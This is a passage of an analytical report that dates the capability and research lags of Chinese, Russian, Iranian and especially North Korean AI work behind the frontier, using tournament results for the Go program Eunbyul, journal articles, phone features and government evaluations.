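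The lag also depends on when it is measured. A follower is closest to the frontier when it releases a new model, then falls further behind until its next release. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 but ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A lag measured at release will therefore usually be shorter than an average like Epoch's, which also includes the weeks after the best open-weight model comes out.

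Sources disagree about whether the lag is growing. CAISI's May 2026 chart shows the United States increasing its lead. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objects that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that the Artificial Analysis index shows a roughly constant gap. The objection somewhat weakens the evidence for a trend, because a fitted line depends on which models and tests are included. It is less convincing against the finding that V4 resembled GPT-5, because CAISI published the individual scores for that comparison.

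Several other published figures are too imprecise to use as reference values. A 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts China three to 12 months behind, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives the gap as about 3% of performance, a record low, but converting that to months requires knowing how fast the score was rising.

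The newest measurements, from autumn 2026, mostly show longer lags than those from the summer. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor model, performed as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models had six to seven months earlier. In September it had found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from November, cites an estimate of three to six months by the software organisation Mozilla and suggests that the lag could grow to nine. That forecast rests on reports that Chinese companies are losing access to rented American chips and that American companies are getting better at blocking distillation.

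One November result points the other way. An Israeli security company, A Security, had seven models look for flaws planted in newly built web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws, more than any of the five closed models, and that GLM-5.3 matched or beat them. None of the models could have trained on the applications, so the usual explanation for high Chinese scores does not apply. But the company tested no Anthropic model, and finding planted flaws in a web application is probably easier than breaking into a modern browser.

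The best estimate for late 2026 seems to be that Chinese laboratories take six to eight months to release a model as good as an American one, judged by tests the developer could not choose. For open-weight models, four months is a fair estimate if a statistical tie counts as catching up.

### Russia and Iran

Russia and Iran resemble North Korea more than China does, in that sanctions restrict their access to advanced chips and their AI industries are much smaller than China's. It is also harder to tell how far their models lag behind the frontier. The government evaluations above cover Chinese models, so most of the evidence comes from the Russian and Iranian developers themselves.

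Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, released the weights of YaLM 100B in June 2022, 25 months after the GPT-3 paper. It had trained the model from scratch on 800 Nvidia A100 chips for 65 days. The model matches GPT-3 in method and approximate scale, with 100 billion weights to GPT-3's 175 billion. The release shows a research lag of about two years, almost the same as Meta's, but provides little evidence of the model's capability.

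Russian companies were much faster to follow ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched on 30 November 2022. The state-controlled bank Sber opened its chatbot GigaChat to invited testers on 24 April 2023, a deployment lag of just under five months. This is a lower limit, because the public got access later. Yandex added YandexGPT to its voice assistant on 17 May, five and a half months after ChatGPT's launch. Both companies had trained large Russian language models before ChatGPT, so they mainly had to turn these into products that could hold a conversation.

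In November 2025, Sber released the weights of a 702-billion-parameter GigaChat model, which it says it trained from scratch, although the network design closely follows DeepSeek's. Yandex said in early 2025 that it had started training YandexGPT 5 Pro from the open weights of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Yandex had built a 100-billion-parameter model on its own three years earlier, but evidently found it more efficient to start from a Chinese one. The date of a Russian release therefore no longer shows how long Russian developers would need to reach that level on their own.

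Iranian developers have relied on foreign weights more openly. In January 2024, six months after Meta released Llama 2, researchers in Tehran described PersianMind, a version of Llama 2 with 10,000 Persian word pieces added to its vocabulary and further training on nearly two billion pieces of Persian text. Its makers reported that it performed comparably in Persian to GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time. In 2024 the Iranian company Part released Dorna, a Persian model built on Llama 3, within a few months of Meta's release.

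The Iranian state moved more slowly. In March 2025, 27 months after ChatGPT's release, the government presented a prototype of a national AI platform it had developed with Sharif University of Technology. Officials said the platform used open-source components and would keep working if the country lost its internet connection. A prototype shown at a ceremony is weak evidence of a working service, so 27 months is again a lower limit. It also measures how long the government took to organise a project, since Iranian researchers had been adapting foreign models for more than a year by then.

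### The reference values

The table gives the best-dated pairs.

| Frontier event | Follower event | What matched | Lag | Public at the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Gokaslan and Cohen's model, August 2019 | Same size, similar text prediction | 6 months | Paper, smaller versions' weights |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Gopher, December 2020 (then secret) | Better model | 7 months | Paper |
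| GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 | Explicit replication, equally good | 23 months | Paper, later also other groups' papers and software |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | YaLM 100B, June 2022 | Same method, similar scale | 25 months | As for OPT-175B |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | GigaChat, April 2023 | First product of its kind, invited testers only | 5 months | Hosted service, papers on related methods |
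| GPT-4, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | WeirdML score | 16 months | Hosted service, report without the method |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | PersianMind, January 2024 | Persian model built on its weights | 6 months | Paper, code to run it, weights |
| o1 preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | First capable open reasoning model | 4 months | Hosted service, outline of the method |
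| GPT-5, August 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI, five fields | 8 months | Hosted service |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI, overall | 6 months | Hosted service |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | UK AISI, 70 cyber tasks | 4 months | Hosted service |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | UK AISI, network attack | Just under 7 months | Hosted service |

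The table lists only successes, so it understates the typical lag. Many groups that wanted a GPT-3 of their own never trained one.

### What these followers had that North Korea lacks

Every follower in the table that trained a large model had access to many advanced chips. Yandex had 800 A100s. Chinese companies have rented computing time in data centres elsewhere in Asia. When the US government tightened the rules on such rentals in 2026, Z.ai had to postpone releases, according to Tom's Hardware. If losing part of its rented capacity can set back a company of that size, a country with no visible supply of these chips should expect a far longer delay for anything it trains from scratch.

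The Chinese laboratories could also query frontier models on a large scale. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a November report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The FBI and two other US agencies had made a similar accusation in September. Several of the Chinese companies deny it, and the committee has a political interest in the finding. If it is even partly right, the short lags of 2025 and 2026 depended on hosted services as well as published research. Few North Koreans have internet access, and OpenAI bans users from the country, so North Korea would find extraction on that scale much harder to carry out and to hide.

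Money and customers matter too. Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025 and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Many people use its models and report their faults. Outsiders can say that GLM-5.2 was six months behind only because they can download its weights and test them. North Korea has published no comparable model, so nobody can measure its capability lag in the same way.

Iran's route of adapting foreign weights is the one most open to North Korea. A group that takes it starts only as far behind the frontier as the model it downloads. But the best open-weight models are too large for ordinary computers, and CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. A North Korean institute with a few such cards and someone able to download the files could then have been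 about a year behind in capability without training its own model.

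## Dating North Korea's AI research, 1997 to 2016

North Korea had no large language models to copy up to 2016, and outsiders could not test most of what its researchers wrote about. The evidence from that period consists of short journal articles, state announcements, results from foreign tournaments for Go-playing programs, and South Korean writing about all of these.

### Reading North Korean sources

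A domestic journal article proves that someone at a North Korean institution was writing about a method by the issue date. It is weak evidence that the resulting program worked, and no evidence that the author was the first in the country to try the method. Identifying the author is often harder than dating the article. 38 North searched for Ri Jong Hyok, the lead author of a 2022 article on wargaming, and found a Ri Jonghyok at Kim Il Sung University who had written papers with Chinese scientists. They may be the same person, but the journal gave no details about its author, and the name is not rare. A shared affiliation, co-author or narrow subject would make such a match much more reliable.

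State media reports prove that the authorities wanted to show something on a given date, but any performance figures in them need outside testing. Even Choi Hyun-kyu of the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information, who rates North Korean researchers' grasp of algorithms highly, told a forum in May 2026 that the country's stated AI performance needs verification, according to the South Korean outlet Money Today.

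Foreign contests are the best evidence for these years. The organisers publish dates and scores, and the losers have good reason to complain about cheating. But a contest tests only the program, so it doesn't show who wrote the program or how. South Korean studies add expertise, but many rely on the same journals and broadcasts, so a study and the article it cites count as one piece of evidence.

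Press claims about the Go program need checking, because two articles reported real victories under the wrong tournament name. In September 2006 the Korea Times reported that the program had won the FOST Cup, a Japanese tournament, three years running (Kim, 2006). The tournament list at computer-go.info has no FOST Cup after 1999, and the program had won three consecutive Gifu Challenges, also in Japan. In 2011 another article credited it with winning the "UED Cup". In *Eunbyul 2010*, a discussion among Go players, Karjalainen and Fairbairn worked out that this was probably the UEC Cup, which a program called KCC Igo had won.

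The program has also gone by several names, so a search for any one of them misses much of its record. It is called Eunbyul ("silver star") in Korean, and it has competed or been sold as Silver Igo, KCC Igo, Silver Star and Ginsei Igo.

### Two neural-network papers

Jong Yong Thae's three-page 1997 article appeared in that year's sixth issue of the journal *Electronics*. Its title translates as "A method of vector quantization by a single-layer neural network".

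Vector quantization compresses data by replacing each item with the nearest entry in a small codebook and storing only that entry's index. An item might be a short slice of speech described by ten numbers. A single-layer network can learn the codebook by treating each unit's weights *w* as one entry. For every training example *x*, it moves the nearest entry a small step towards *x*: *w* ← *w* + η(*x* − *w*), where η sets the step size.

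The Finnish researcher Teuvo Kohonen described a network of this general kind in 1982. In July 1988 Nasser Nasrabadi and Yushu Feng presented a paper that used Kohonen's network for vector quantization of images, which matches Jong's title much more closely. The research lag is about nine years from their paper and 15 from Kohonen's, but the longer figure compares a specific use with the general idea behind it. By 1990 several American groups had published variants of the learning rule, and if Jong started from one of those, the lag is about seven years. The words "a method" in his title suggest that he developed his own variant, so nine years may slightly overstate the lag.

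These figures are upper limits on how long the technique took to reach North Korea, because it may have arrived before it first appeared publicly there. They would be higher, though, if there is an even earlier foreign paper on the same use.

The second article appeared in 2006, in the third issue of *Meteorology and Hydrology*. In two pages, Han Hyok Il and Jong Hye Gyong present a method for forecasting air pollution concentrations with a neural network. Such a network typically takes recent pollution and weather readings as inputs and predicts the concentration some hours later.

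In 1993, Marija Božnar and two colleagues in Slovenia published a method of this kind for sulphur dioxide around a power station. The research lag is 13 years. By 1998 a British review had collected many uses of neural networks in atmospheric science, so the idea had been easy to find for at least eight years when the North Korean article came out.

Jong's article shows that North Korea had working knowledge of neural networks by 1997, so at least nine of the 13 years passed after the basic technique had arrived. Training a small network on weather records needed only an ordinary computer. The delay probably has more to do with when the meteorologists became interested, or when they had enough measurements. A lag between applications reflects priorities as well as access. Two papers are too few to separate them, so we can't conclude that North Korea fell further behind in the years between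 the papers.

### Eunbyul, the Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Programmers found it much harder than chess because there are far more possible moves and no simple way to calculate who is ahead.

Sources disagree about which organisation built Eunbyul. *Reverse Engineering North Korea's Gaming Economy* (Anonymous 22-01) dates the program to 1997 and attributes it to the Korea Computer Center (KCC), a state software developer launched in 1990 that also did AI research. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Chips Stacked to Master Japanese Chess* names a state trading enterprise called Silver Star, which closed after the 1998 season. Its 22 or 23 games staff then moved to KCC. This version fits the tournament lists better, since the program competed as Silver Igo until 1998 and as KCC Igo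 from 1999. computer-go.info's *1998 Ing Computer Goe Cup* (1998) describes the 1998 program as the joint work of four North Koreans. The results page for the program's first listed contest originally called it Japanese because a Japanese company sold it, and computer-go.info later added a correction.

Go programs of that time relied on handwritten rules and patterns. According to Jee, a South Korean programmer, his program GoMaster first classified each group of stones as dead, alive or in danger, and rated how firmly each pair of stones was connected on a five-level scale. Separate routines for openings, standard corner sequences, captures and cuts then looked for the next move. The leading program, Handtalk, by the retired Chinese chemistry professor Chen Zhixing, also depended on a large store of patterns. None of these programs was strong by human standards. In 1997 Handtalk beat young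 professionals only after receiving 11 extra stones at the start.

The table gives Eunbyul's main results.

| Date | Event | Entrants | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 1997 | Ing Cup, San Francisco | 10 | Fourth, 7 wins and 2 losses |
| August 1998 | FOST Cup, Tokyo | 19 or 38 | First, 6–0 |
| September 1999 | FOST Cup, Tokyo | 16 | First, 7–1 |
| November 1999 | Ing Cup, Shanghai | 16 | Third, 4–2 |
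| August 2003 | Gifu Challenge, Ogaki | 17 | First |
| October 2004 | Gifu Challenge, Ogaki | 13 | First |
| October 2005 | Gifu Challenge, Ogaki | 18 | First |
| September–October 2006 | Gifu Challenge, Ogaki | 17 | First |
| November 2009 | UEC Cup, Tokyo | 16 | First |

The 1998 victory is less impressive than it looks because Chen had replaced Handtalk with Goemate, a partly rewritten successor that, by his own account, had won only a third of more than 50 games against the old version. Two sites list the North Koreans first in Tokyo but differ on the number of entrants and on second place. The University of Alberta's *Computer Go Tournament Results* lists Goemate second, while computer-go.info's press page lists a team of one Russian and two South Koreans.

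In 1999 Eunbyul and Go4++, a British program, both finished the FOST Cup with seven wins and one loss, and Eunbyul took the title. Two months later, in Shanghai, Eunbyul lost to Goemate and to the American program Many Faces of Go, as the table of games at computer-go.info (1999) shows. Eunbyul also faced serious opponents at the Gifu Challenges. In 2003 Many Faces came fifth there and the free program GNU Go sixth, according to the GNU Project's *GNU Go in tournaments*. Three months later, GNU Go won the Computer Olympiad, a separate annual event.

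Chen accused the North Koreans of copying Handtalk and published pieces of the program's code as evidence. The chief judge of the 1998 tournament said that Silver Igo imitated Handtalk's ideas, as many programs did, but was not a direct copy. The North Koreans kept the title. The accusation still affected the program years later. Watkins, in *Historical Examples*, cites a message saying that the Computer Olympiad had rejected the program's registration in 2008 over "past problems" in other tournaments, and another source that reports a refusal in 2009 even though KCC had largely rewritten the program by then.

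The accusation of copying affects the research lag more than the capability lag. If the North Koreans did take Handtalk apart, their research lag is best measured from November 1993, when Handtalk won its first Ing Cup, and they needed four years and nine months to produce a champion from its ideas. The capability lag depends on playing strength, even if the code was borrowed. By that measure, Eunbyul's lag was close to zero in 1998 and 1999 and again from 2003 to 2006, in a period when the country's neural-network papers were nine and 13 years behind.

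Much of the explanation is that few people worked at the frontier. Until 1998, nearly every Go program was written by one person working alone. Michael Reiss, who wrote Go4++, told the Los Angeles Times that good secretaries earned more than he did. North Korea, hoping to earn hard currency, could assign a state-paid team to the problem. Rival programs were on sale, so the team could test its own program against them and use them as models.

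Hardware also mattered little. One European programmer said in 1998 that time was the one thing his program didn't lack, and Handtalk did no calculation while its opponent was thinking. Because these programs had time to spare on an ordinary computer, a richer country's machines gave little advantage. So Eunbyul is good evidence that skilled North Koreans could match the frontier when the work needed few people and little computing power, but it is little evidence of how they did in fields that needed more of either.

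### The switch to Monte Carlo tree search

In 2006 a different approach began to displace hand-written Go knowledge. A Monte Carlo program judges a position by playing it out to the end thousands of times with largely random moves and counting the wins. Monte Carlo tree search adds a rule for where to spend these trial games. In the version that Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in September 2006, the program picks the move *i* with the highest value of

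wᵢ/nᵢ + c√(ln N / nᵢ)

where nᵢ is the number of trial games that began with the move, wᵢ is how many of those the program won, N is the total number of trial games from that position, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well, the second moves that have had few trials. As the trials accumulate, the program concentrates on the promising moves and looks further ahead along them.

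The French program Crazy Stone, a pioneer of Monte Carlo methods in Go, won the Computer Olympiad on the 9-by-9 board in May 2006. Another French program, MoGo, won on the full board in June 2007. Coulom's *Crazy Stone wins First UEC Cup* describes how far these methods had spread by that December. Coulom's program won, MoGo came third, and Aya, which the Japanese programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had already rewritten to use Monte Carlo methods, came fourth. Katsunari was the only program of the old type in the top five. Eunbyul was not among the 27 entrants.

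In September 2006, a KCC engineer and a professional Go player took part in an eight-day workshop, arranged by the program's South Korean distributor, to decide whether to improve the existing program or write a new one. They chose to write a new engine that would use expert knowledge of tactics to narrow the choice of moves, a more elaborate form of the old approach. This account comes from an article by Choi Sung, a South Korean computer scientist, reproduced in North Korean Economy Watch's *The DPRK's artificial intelligence "Go" software*. It was published in January 2011, over four years after the workshop, and may differ from an account written at the time.

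Choi also reports that the 2010 edition of Eunbyul added Monte Carlo search to the 2006 version, and he identifies this edition as the winner of the UEC Cup in November 2009. If so, the research lag was at most 38 months from the September 2006 paper, or 42 months from Crazy Stone's victory that May. The refusal at the 2008 Olympiad had removed an earlier chance to show the method in public. Yamashita, an independent programmer in Japan, needed at most 15 months from the paper, so the North Koreans may have been up to two years slower than he was.

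They combined the new search with older Go knowledge, which preserved years of work on patterns and tactics. Smart Games' *The Many Faces of Go, Version 12* presents the American program as the only one to do this, but Eunbyul 2010, as Choi describes it, seems to have done much the same.

Eunbyul became much stronger between 2006 and 2010, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Choi puts the 2006 version at level 6 on the Korea Baduk Association's scale, a middling amateur level, and the 2010 version at 2-dan, a strong amateur level, after 54 wins and 46 losses on a South Korean Go website. The two ratings come from different scales, and a winning rate based on 100 games has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The 2009 title suggests that Eunbyul had returned to the leading group, but it was probably not clearly the best program, because the Japanese program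 Zen had won full-board tournaments in Spain that May and in Taiwan that October.

Computer-go.info lists no win for KCC Igo from 2010 to 2017, when the list ends. Kang's *North Korea was once AI powerhouse*, an article on a 2017 study by the Korea Development Bank, attributes this to a lack of further technical support. Monte Carlo search had made computing power valuable, since a faster machine plays more trial games per move. According to the article, Eunbyul ran on 16 processors in 2010. MoGo had used 800 processor cores for an exhibition game against a professional in 2008.

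### Deep learning and AlphaGo

On 28 January 2016 researchers at Google DeepMind published their paper on the Go program AlphaGo. According to an April 2016 article in the Japanese computing journal *Joho Shori*, AlphaGo used deep neural networks and reinforcement learning to evaluate Go positions and combined these with Monte Carlo tree search. It won 99.8% of its games against existing programs and all five against the European champion. In March 2015 a leading program had beaten the professional Cho Chikun, who holds the title of 25th Honinbo, with a four-stone head start but lost with three. Experts had expected programs to need about another decade to beat a professional without a head start. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

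Some accounts make Eunbyul look more advanced than it was by comparing it to AlphaGo. Analytics India Magazine's *Is The AI Boom Over For North Korea?* quotes a 2018 study as saying that the two programs' core technology was "no different", since both used Monte Carlo tree search. But Eunbyul won most of its titles, in 1998, 1999 and from 2003 to 2006, without this search, which its developers added only after the 2006 version. Its later edition used the search, as every leading Go program did by then, but no description of Eunbyul 2010 mentions the deep networks that made AlphaGo so much stronger.

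It is harder to tell whether Eunbyul ever adopted deep learning. The Japanese edition has been on sale since April 1999, and a flyer from the Nihon Ki-in, the Japanese Go association, advertised version 23 with the "latest AI" in March 2026. The flyer doesn't list the playing engine's developers. Volunteers abroad have published strong deep-learning Go programs, with code and trained weights, since 2017, and a Japanese publisher could have put one of these in the product and kept the old name. The flyer therefore doesn't show whether or when North Korea began using deep learning, so the lag for this step remains unknown.

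Analytics India Magazine, relying on the same 2018 study, says that North Korea used deep learning to substantially improve its speech-recognition software, Ryongnamsan, in 2016. Google had put deep neural networks into Android's speech recognition in 2012. If the claim is correct and outsiders could use the improved version that year, the deployment lag was about four years. This is a second-hand claim about software that no outsider is known to have tested, so it deserves much less weight than the tournament results.

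### Standards and institutes

North Korea adopted national standards for AI terms in the early 2000s. The International Organization for Standardization had published vocabularies for basic AI concepts and expert systems in 1995, for machine learning in 1997 and for neural networks in 1999. If the North Korean standards followed these, the lag could be from one year to about eight, depending on which parts are compared. Such a standard is better evidence of coordination than of skill, because officials usually fix the Korean word for a concept when several institutions are already using the concept, or when they want institutions to start using it.

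The founding dates of the research bodies are more certain, but they are just as hard to convert into a lag. The government's Artificial Intelligence Research Institute dates from 2013 and Kim Il Sung University's High-Technology Development Center from 2014. Foreign companies were expanding their AI research at the same time. The Chinese search company Baidu opened a deep-learning institute in January 2013, and Facebook set up its AI laboratory that December. So North Korean officials seem to have noticed the field's importance at about the same time as everyone else. But the new institutes' names and founding dates don't show what they could do, or even whether their staff were using deep learning.

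### South Korean estimates

Several South Korean assessments describe North Korea's standing in words or ranks that cannot be converted into years. Choi Sung called Eunbyul 2010 the best AI Go program in the world, based on its tournament victory, its rating and its sales in Japan, but the program was on sale in South Korea and a South Korean company was helping to develop it. A 2004 article in the South Korean magazine *Digital Contents* described North Korean animation and mobile games as better than expected, based on a handful of joint productions and games available in the South. Neither assessment is much evidence about the state of AI research as a whole.

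The Korea Development Bank study is broader. As Kang summarises it, North Korea started developing AI in 1990, made "substantial progress", and divided its research organisation into four sections in 2015. The study cites Eunbyul and Ryongnamsan as the main achievements, and predicts that a lack of money for hardware and software will stop the country from reaching its goals. It does not give the lag in years, or a set of North Korean and foreign events from which to compute an average lag.

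The most specific comparison is between Eunbyul's 16 processors in 2010 and the 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs that AlphaGo used against Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo had 120 times as many processors, not counting the GPUs, but the two machines are six years apart and ran different kinds of program. Calculating a lag would require knowing when the leading foreign programs last ran on 16 processors and when a North Korean program first had as many processors as they did. Some foreign teams had passed Eunbyul's 2010 hardware by 2008, when MoGo ran on 800 cores. No public record gives a date for North Korea catching up.

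## Dating North Korea's AI research, 2017 to 2026

North Korea's AI work left more evidence after 2016 than before, but none as good as the results of the tournaments in which foreign organisers had tested its Go program Eunbyul. Its researchers published in foreign and domestic journals, its companies advertised phones with AI features, and in October 2026 Kim Il Sung University exhibited the Fountain of Wisdom chatbot. Most of these events have fairly firm dates, but it is hard to work out what the North Koreans had built by each date, and so which foreign event to compare it with.

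### Counting papers

After his first survey of North Korean AI, Kim Hyuk counted the country's papers for *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research*, published by 38 North. He searched Scopus, the database that the RAND researchers had used for China, with about 800 terms from North Korea's national standards for AI vocabulary and the index of an AI textbook. He found 161 papers with North Korean authors for 2017 to 2023, which put the country 145th out of 160, about level with Togo and Swaziland. China came first with about 860,000.

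Kim's count leaves out North Korea's own journals, as he points out, and this is its most serious gap. Yoon lists 19 articles on AI and computer networks from the January 2025 issues of three of these journals, and about 15 of the articles concern AI. Kim's 161 papers average 23 a year, so those three issues contain about two thirds as many AI papers as he found in a typical year. If each journal printed four such issues a year, the three would publish around 60 AI papers a year.

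The total is rough in other ways too. Kim's search terms include general statistical methods, such as principal component analysis, so some of the 161 papers may have little to do with AI. He left out terms for speech analysis and synthesis, although North Koreans work on speech. He also had to correct entries that assigned South Korean institutions to the North, and a few dozen such mistakes would have noticeably changed a total this small.

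Even a perfect count of papers would not measure the lag, because a country with 20 excellent researchers could work at the frontier and still rank near the bottom. The RAND measure, which is the time one country takes to match another's annual number of papers, gives an absurd result here. American researchers published 75 papers on neural networks alone in 1987, while North Korea averaged 23 a year on all of AI. By this measure North Korea was more than 30 years behind, although its researchers were using methods from the 2010s. Kim concludes that North Korea lags behind the leading countries in academic research, but he doesn't say by how many years, and his data couldn't support an estimate.

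The individual papers are more useful for dating, but they need careful interpretation. In 2017 two North Koreans and two colleagues, in China and the United States, published a method for controlling industrial robot motors with a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs. The network's design dates from 1990. Since nobody outside the team knows who contributed what, the paper is weak evidence of what the North Koreans could do alone, as are the roughly 70 papers with Chinese co-authors. In 2019 two authors at Pyongyang University of Science and Technology and one at an American university's South Korean campus published a study on recognising printed Chinese characters. They used simple methods, such as comparing each character with the most similar stored examples, although foreign groups had been using deep networks for this task for years. This doesn't prove that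 they were behind, because they may have chosen simple methods that need less data and computing power.

A paper can use an old method and still lag only slightly behind current research. In one nuclear engineering paper, Ho Il Mun, So Chol and their colleagues at Kim Il Sung University used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines its best solutions, to arrange fuel in a reactor core. 38 North dates the paper to 2022 in its text and to April 2021 in a caption. Foreign engineers had applied genetic algorithms to this problem by the mid-1990s, which suggests a research lag of more than 25 years. But the North Koreans reported that their version was faster and found better arrangements than other published versions, and a foreign journal accepted the paper. If the comparison was fair, they had caught up with the rival methods they cited.

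### Methods in the domestic journals

In 2022, *Information Science* published an article by Ri Jong Hyok and Hwang Chol Hyon on reinforcement learning in battle games. Their program earned a higher reward for winning, hitting the enemy with a larger share of its artillery shells, and surviving a larger share of the battle. Ri and Hwang chose reinforcement learning because they thought it ran faster than the alternatives.

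In September 2012 two researchers in New Zealand, Stefan Wender and Ian Watson, presented a program that learned in the same general way to fight small battles in the computer game StarCraft. The research lag measured from their paper is about ten years. If Ri and Hwang used a deep network, a better match is a StarCraft program that Facebook researchers described in September 2016, which would reduce the lag to about six years. 38 North's account doesn't mention a deep network, so ten years is the safer figure. It is an upper limit, because North Korean military researchers may have used the method earlier without publishing.

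A later military claim cannot be dated in this way. In May 2026 North Korean state media said that a cruise missile test had involved AI guidance, according to The Independent's *North Korea ‘admits using artificial intelligence’ in new missile test* (2026). "AI" here could mean anything from a decades-old technique for matching camera images to a recent neural network, so there is no obvious foreign event to compare the claim with.

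The January 2025 articles are the best available sample of ordinary civilian research. Their designs include YOLO, U-Net, LSTM and GAN. Foreign researchers published LSTM in 1997, GAN in 2014, and U-Net and YOLO in 2015, so Yoon is too generous in calling these the latest deep-learning models. A fairer measure of the lag starts from the first foreign paper that applied a similar method to the same problem. The matches below are approximate because they rely on the articles' titles.

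| Subject of the article, January 2025 | Foreign match | Research lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korean speech recognition with a word-level language model that looks ahead | August 2018 | 6 years |
| Fine-dust forecasts that use links between places and times | October 2016 | 8 years |
| Sharpening a single image with a GAN | September 2016 | 8 years |
| Improving a chatbot by deep reinforcement learning | Early 2016 | 9 years |
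| Detecting faces with a chain of neural networks | June 2015 | 10 years |

These lags probably overstate how far behind North Korean researchers are. Journals everywhere publish articles on ten-year-old network designs, because those designs still work and run on cheap computers. Some titles also mention an improvement to a design without specifying the version. One article, for example, improves YOLO for finding small objects. The original YOLO was nearly ten years old, but the newest versions had come out within the previous year.

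The absence of the transformer from all 19 titles is better evidence of a real lag. Google researchers published this network design, which is behind ChatGPT, in June 2017, and by about 2020 it was standard abroad for most work on text. The North Korean article on answering questions instead uses a form of LSTM, which transformers began to displace in that task in 2018. The speech article could involve a transformer without naming it in the title, and three issues are a small sample. Still, a similar set of foreign articles from early 2025 would almost certainly have included several on transformers.

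The research lag in forecasting air pollution fell by about five years, from 13 years in the 2006 article to about eight in the 2025 article on fine dust. A second pollution article in the 2025 issue uses LSTM, but it shares an author with the fine-dust article and so adds little independent evidence. The comparison is also uneven, because the 2006 authors were starting on a new subject, while those in 2025 could build on nearly two decades of domestic work. Even so, it is the closest there is to measuring the same thing twice.

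### Phones and translation

Mangyongdae advertised deep-network face and voice recognition on its 2020 Azalea phones. Apple introduced neural-network face recognition on a phone with the iPhone X in November 2017, so the deployment lag for face recognition is 26 to 37 months, depending on when in 2020 the Azalea phones came out. The lag for voice recognition is about eight years, because Google moved Android's speech recognition to deep networks in 2012.

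The eight-year figure is probably the worse guide, because North Korea had recognition software before it had these phones. NK News' *Facial, voice recognition software on display at North Korean IT exhibit* reports that universities and institutes showed such programs at the 28th national IT exhibition, held from 7 to 13 November. Yoon says the exhibition began in 1990 and was held every year. If it never skipped a year, the 28th was in November 2017, the month the iPhone X was released. But face recognition on desktop computers was already old by then, and NK News doesn't say whether the programs used deep networks.

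Both phone figures rest on the manufacturer's claim, so they are lower limits. They may also reflect trade more than research. Yoon notes that North Korean phones use Chinese parts, and a company that buys a phone's main components abroad can probably buy the recognition software with them.

The deployment lag for Ryongma, Kim Il Sung University's translation program, depends on which foreign program it is compared with. In July 2025 the director of the university's AI institute said that Ryongma translated seven foreign languages and had been on North Korean phones since 2021, according to KBS World's *Bắc Triều Tiên cử các chuyên gia trong lĩnh vực trí tuệ*. Most North Koreans have no internet access, so the comparison should be with a program that translates offline. It is unclear from the director's account whether Ryongma used neural networks in 2021. If it did, the match is the offline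 neural translation that Microsoft released in April 2018 for phones without a special AI chip, and the lag is 33 to 44 months. If it used older techniques, the match is the offline translation that Google offered for Android in March 2013, and the lag is about eight years.

### First work on ChatGPT

The in-depth paper on generative AI that NK Insider reported appeared in January 2024, 13 or 14 months after ChatGPT. It shows that detailed knowledge of the subject reached North Korean researchers within 14 months. It isn't a follower event, because as far as anyone knows its authors reproduced nothing.

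The ChatGPT material filmed at Kim Il Sung University in February 2025 shows the same kind of contact, 23 months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Jung calls the item on screen a program, but The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Success Is a Defeat for the US* calls it a document, and The Korea Times' *N. Korea seen using ChatGPT in AI education* (2025) calls it learning material. The last two descriptions make a live connection to ChatGPT less likely.

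Dr Han Cheol-jin was the researcher who spoke about this work on camera. A Han Chol Jin, the same Korean name spelled differently, co-wrote the January 2025 article on speech recognition. The name alone doesn't prove that they are one person, but it is fairly likely because language models are central to both subjects. If they are, someone who was studying GPT-4 in February had published work on a six-year-old method a month earlier, so a published article can be a poor guide to what its author is reading.

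At the forum in May 2026, Choi Hyun-kyu described the first research that would count as a follower event. According to Money Today, he said a team at Kim Il Sung University had published a paper in 2025 in which it analysed the structure of ChatGPT and LLaMA and made training more efficient. Meta first released LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers in February 2023. Counting from then, the research lag is 23 to 34 months, depending on when in 2025 the paper appeared. If the team analysed Llama 3, released in April 2024, the lag is 9 to 20 months.

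This lag is much shorter than the six to ten years in the January 2025 journals, but it is also less certain. Choi's description is second-hand and gives no title or journal, and "more efficient" could mean anything from a new training method to a small change tested on a tiny model. OpenAI has never published ChatGPT's full design, so the team must have relied on papers about earlier GPT models or on outsiders' reconstructions.

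By the summer of 2025 the university wanted its own chatbot. On 27 June it wrote on its website that the AI institute aimed to use GPT technology to replace even intellectual labour, according to The Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Ventures into AI*. The next month the director told the pro-Pyongyang newspaper Choson Sinbo that research on a Korean-language generative AI was under way. Choi used almost the same words about intellectual labour to describe "Ryongma 1.0", and said the institute was developing it on the model of ChatGPT. The translator has the same name, and the chatbot that the university later showed had a different one. The university may have planned to extend the translator into a chatbot, or Choi's sources may have confused two projects.

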